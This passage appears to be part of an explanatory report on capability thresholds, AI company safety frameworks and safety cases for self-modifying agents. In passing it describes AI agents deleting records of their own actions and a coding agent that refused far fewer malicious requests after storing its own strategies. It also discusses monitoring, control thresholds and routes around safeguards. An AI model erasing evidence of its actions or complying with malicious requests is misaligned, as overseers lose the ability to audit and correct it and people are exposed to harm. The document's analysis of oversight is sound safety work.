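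The capability scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend creates a further problem. It measures logarithmically how far a system's benchmark errors have fallen towards the lowest possible level. A system that starts with four times the minimum error on every benchmark can gain at most ln 4, or about 1.4 units. If the minimum is correct, the score can't become infinite however powerful the system gets, so proving that it stays finite provides no reassurance.

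Even a meaningful bound on capability would not bound behaviour. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests once it had stored its own strategies, although its underlying language model never changed. An agent with a constant benchmark score can do more damage once someone gives it write access to a payroll system.

A capability bound helps when a harm requires more capability than the bound allows. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an argument from "total inability to cause a catastrophe". The argument works well for weak models but stops working as they improve, so a self-improving agent will eventually need a different one.

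OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The growth equations are still relevant, because their feedback doesn't require full autonomy. AI that speeds up human researchers also makes the rate of progress depend on capability.

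### Capability thresholds in company policies

In AI companies' safety policies, "threshold" instead means a level of capability that requires new safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The framework applies these levels to AI self-improvement, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical capabilities.

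A threshold theorem guarantees safety on one side of a value, whereas a policy threshold only determines when a company must do more work. A model below the policy threshold may cause harm that the policy doesn't cover, and the safeguards for a model above it may fail. The company can also change its requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's management makes the final decisions and may adjust the requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk doesn't increase.

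A policy threshold has the advantage that a company can act on it without proof. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capability. According to OpenAI's account from that month, this possibility was enough to require the strictest security for all Astra work, and many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These measures caused significant costs and delays.

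The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that such policies start from a list of worrying scenarios, which will be incomplete. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that developers should instead estimate an approach's total risk and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides some evidence that such lists are incomplete. It reports that a model for long tasks failed during internal use in new ways that existing tests had not caught, and that the company paused access to it. But MIRI's objection also applies to an estimate of total risk, which has to include failures that nobody has thought of.

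In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, the measure of text prediction used in Scrivens's GPT-2 experiment.

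Perplexity alone is a poor basis for a common limit. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A self-modifying agent could therefore become much more capable by improving its harness while its model's perplexity stayed the same. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

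### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the idea to other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

A theorem can be one step in such an argument, and the other steps then have to support its premises. For the DNA synthesizer, the proof shows that the chip blocks every listed sequence. The developer also needs evidence that the list is complete, that nobody can bypass the chip and that customers can't assemble dangerous sequences from fragments. If these premises have failure probabilities of at most 5%, 1% and 2%, the union bound limits the total risk to 8%, and a better proof of the blocking rule would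 not lower that limit.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

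*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If an urgent safety alert goes unanswered for too long, training stops automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security hole, invalidates the case.

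Some of these rules protect parts of the trusted base. For example, OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, which would preserve the kind of evidence that earlier agents deleted. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

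A safety case for a self-modifying agent also has to state which edits it covers, because each accepted edit changes the system that the case describes. Reviewing the whole case after every edit would be safest but very slow for an agent that makes hundreds of edits. The alternative is to base the case on parts that the agent can't change, such as the chip in the synthesizer. The case then stays valid after any edit that leaves those parts and their surroundings alone. A new tool, a wider permission or a newly discovered route around the barrier would require a new review.
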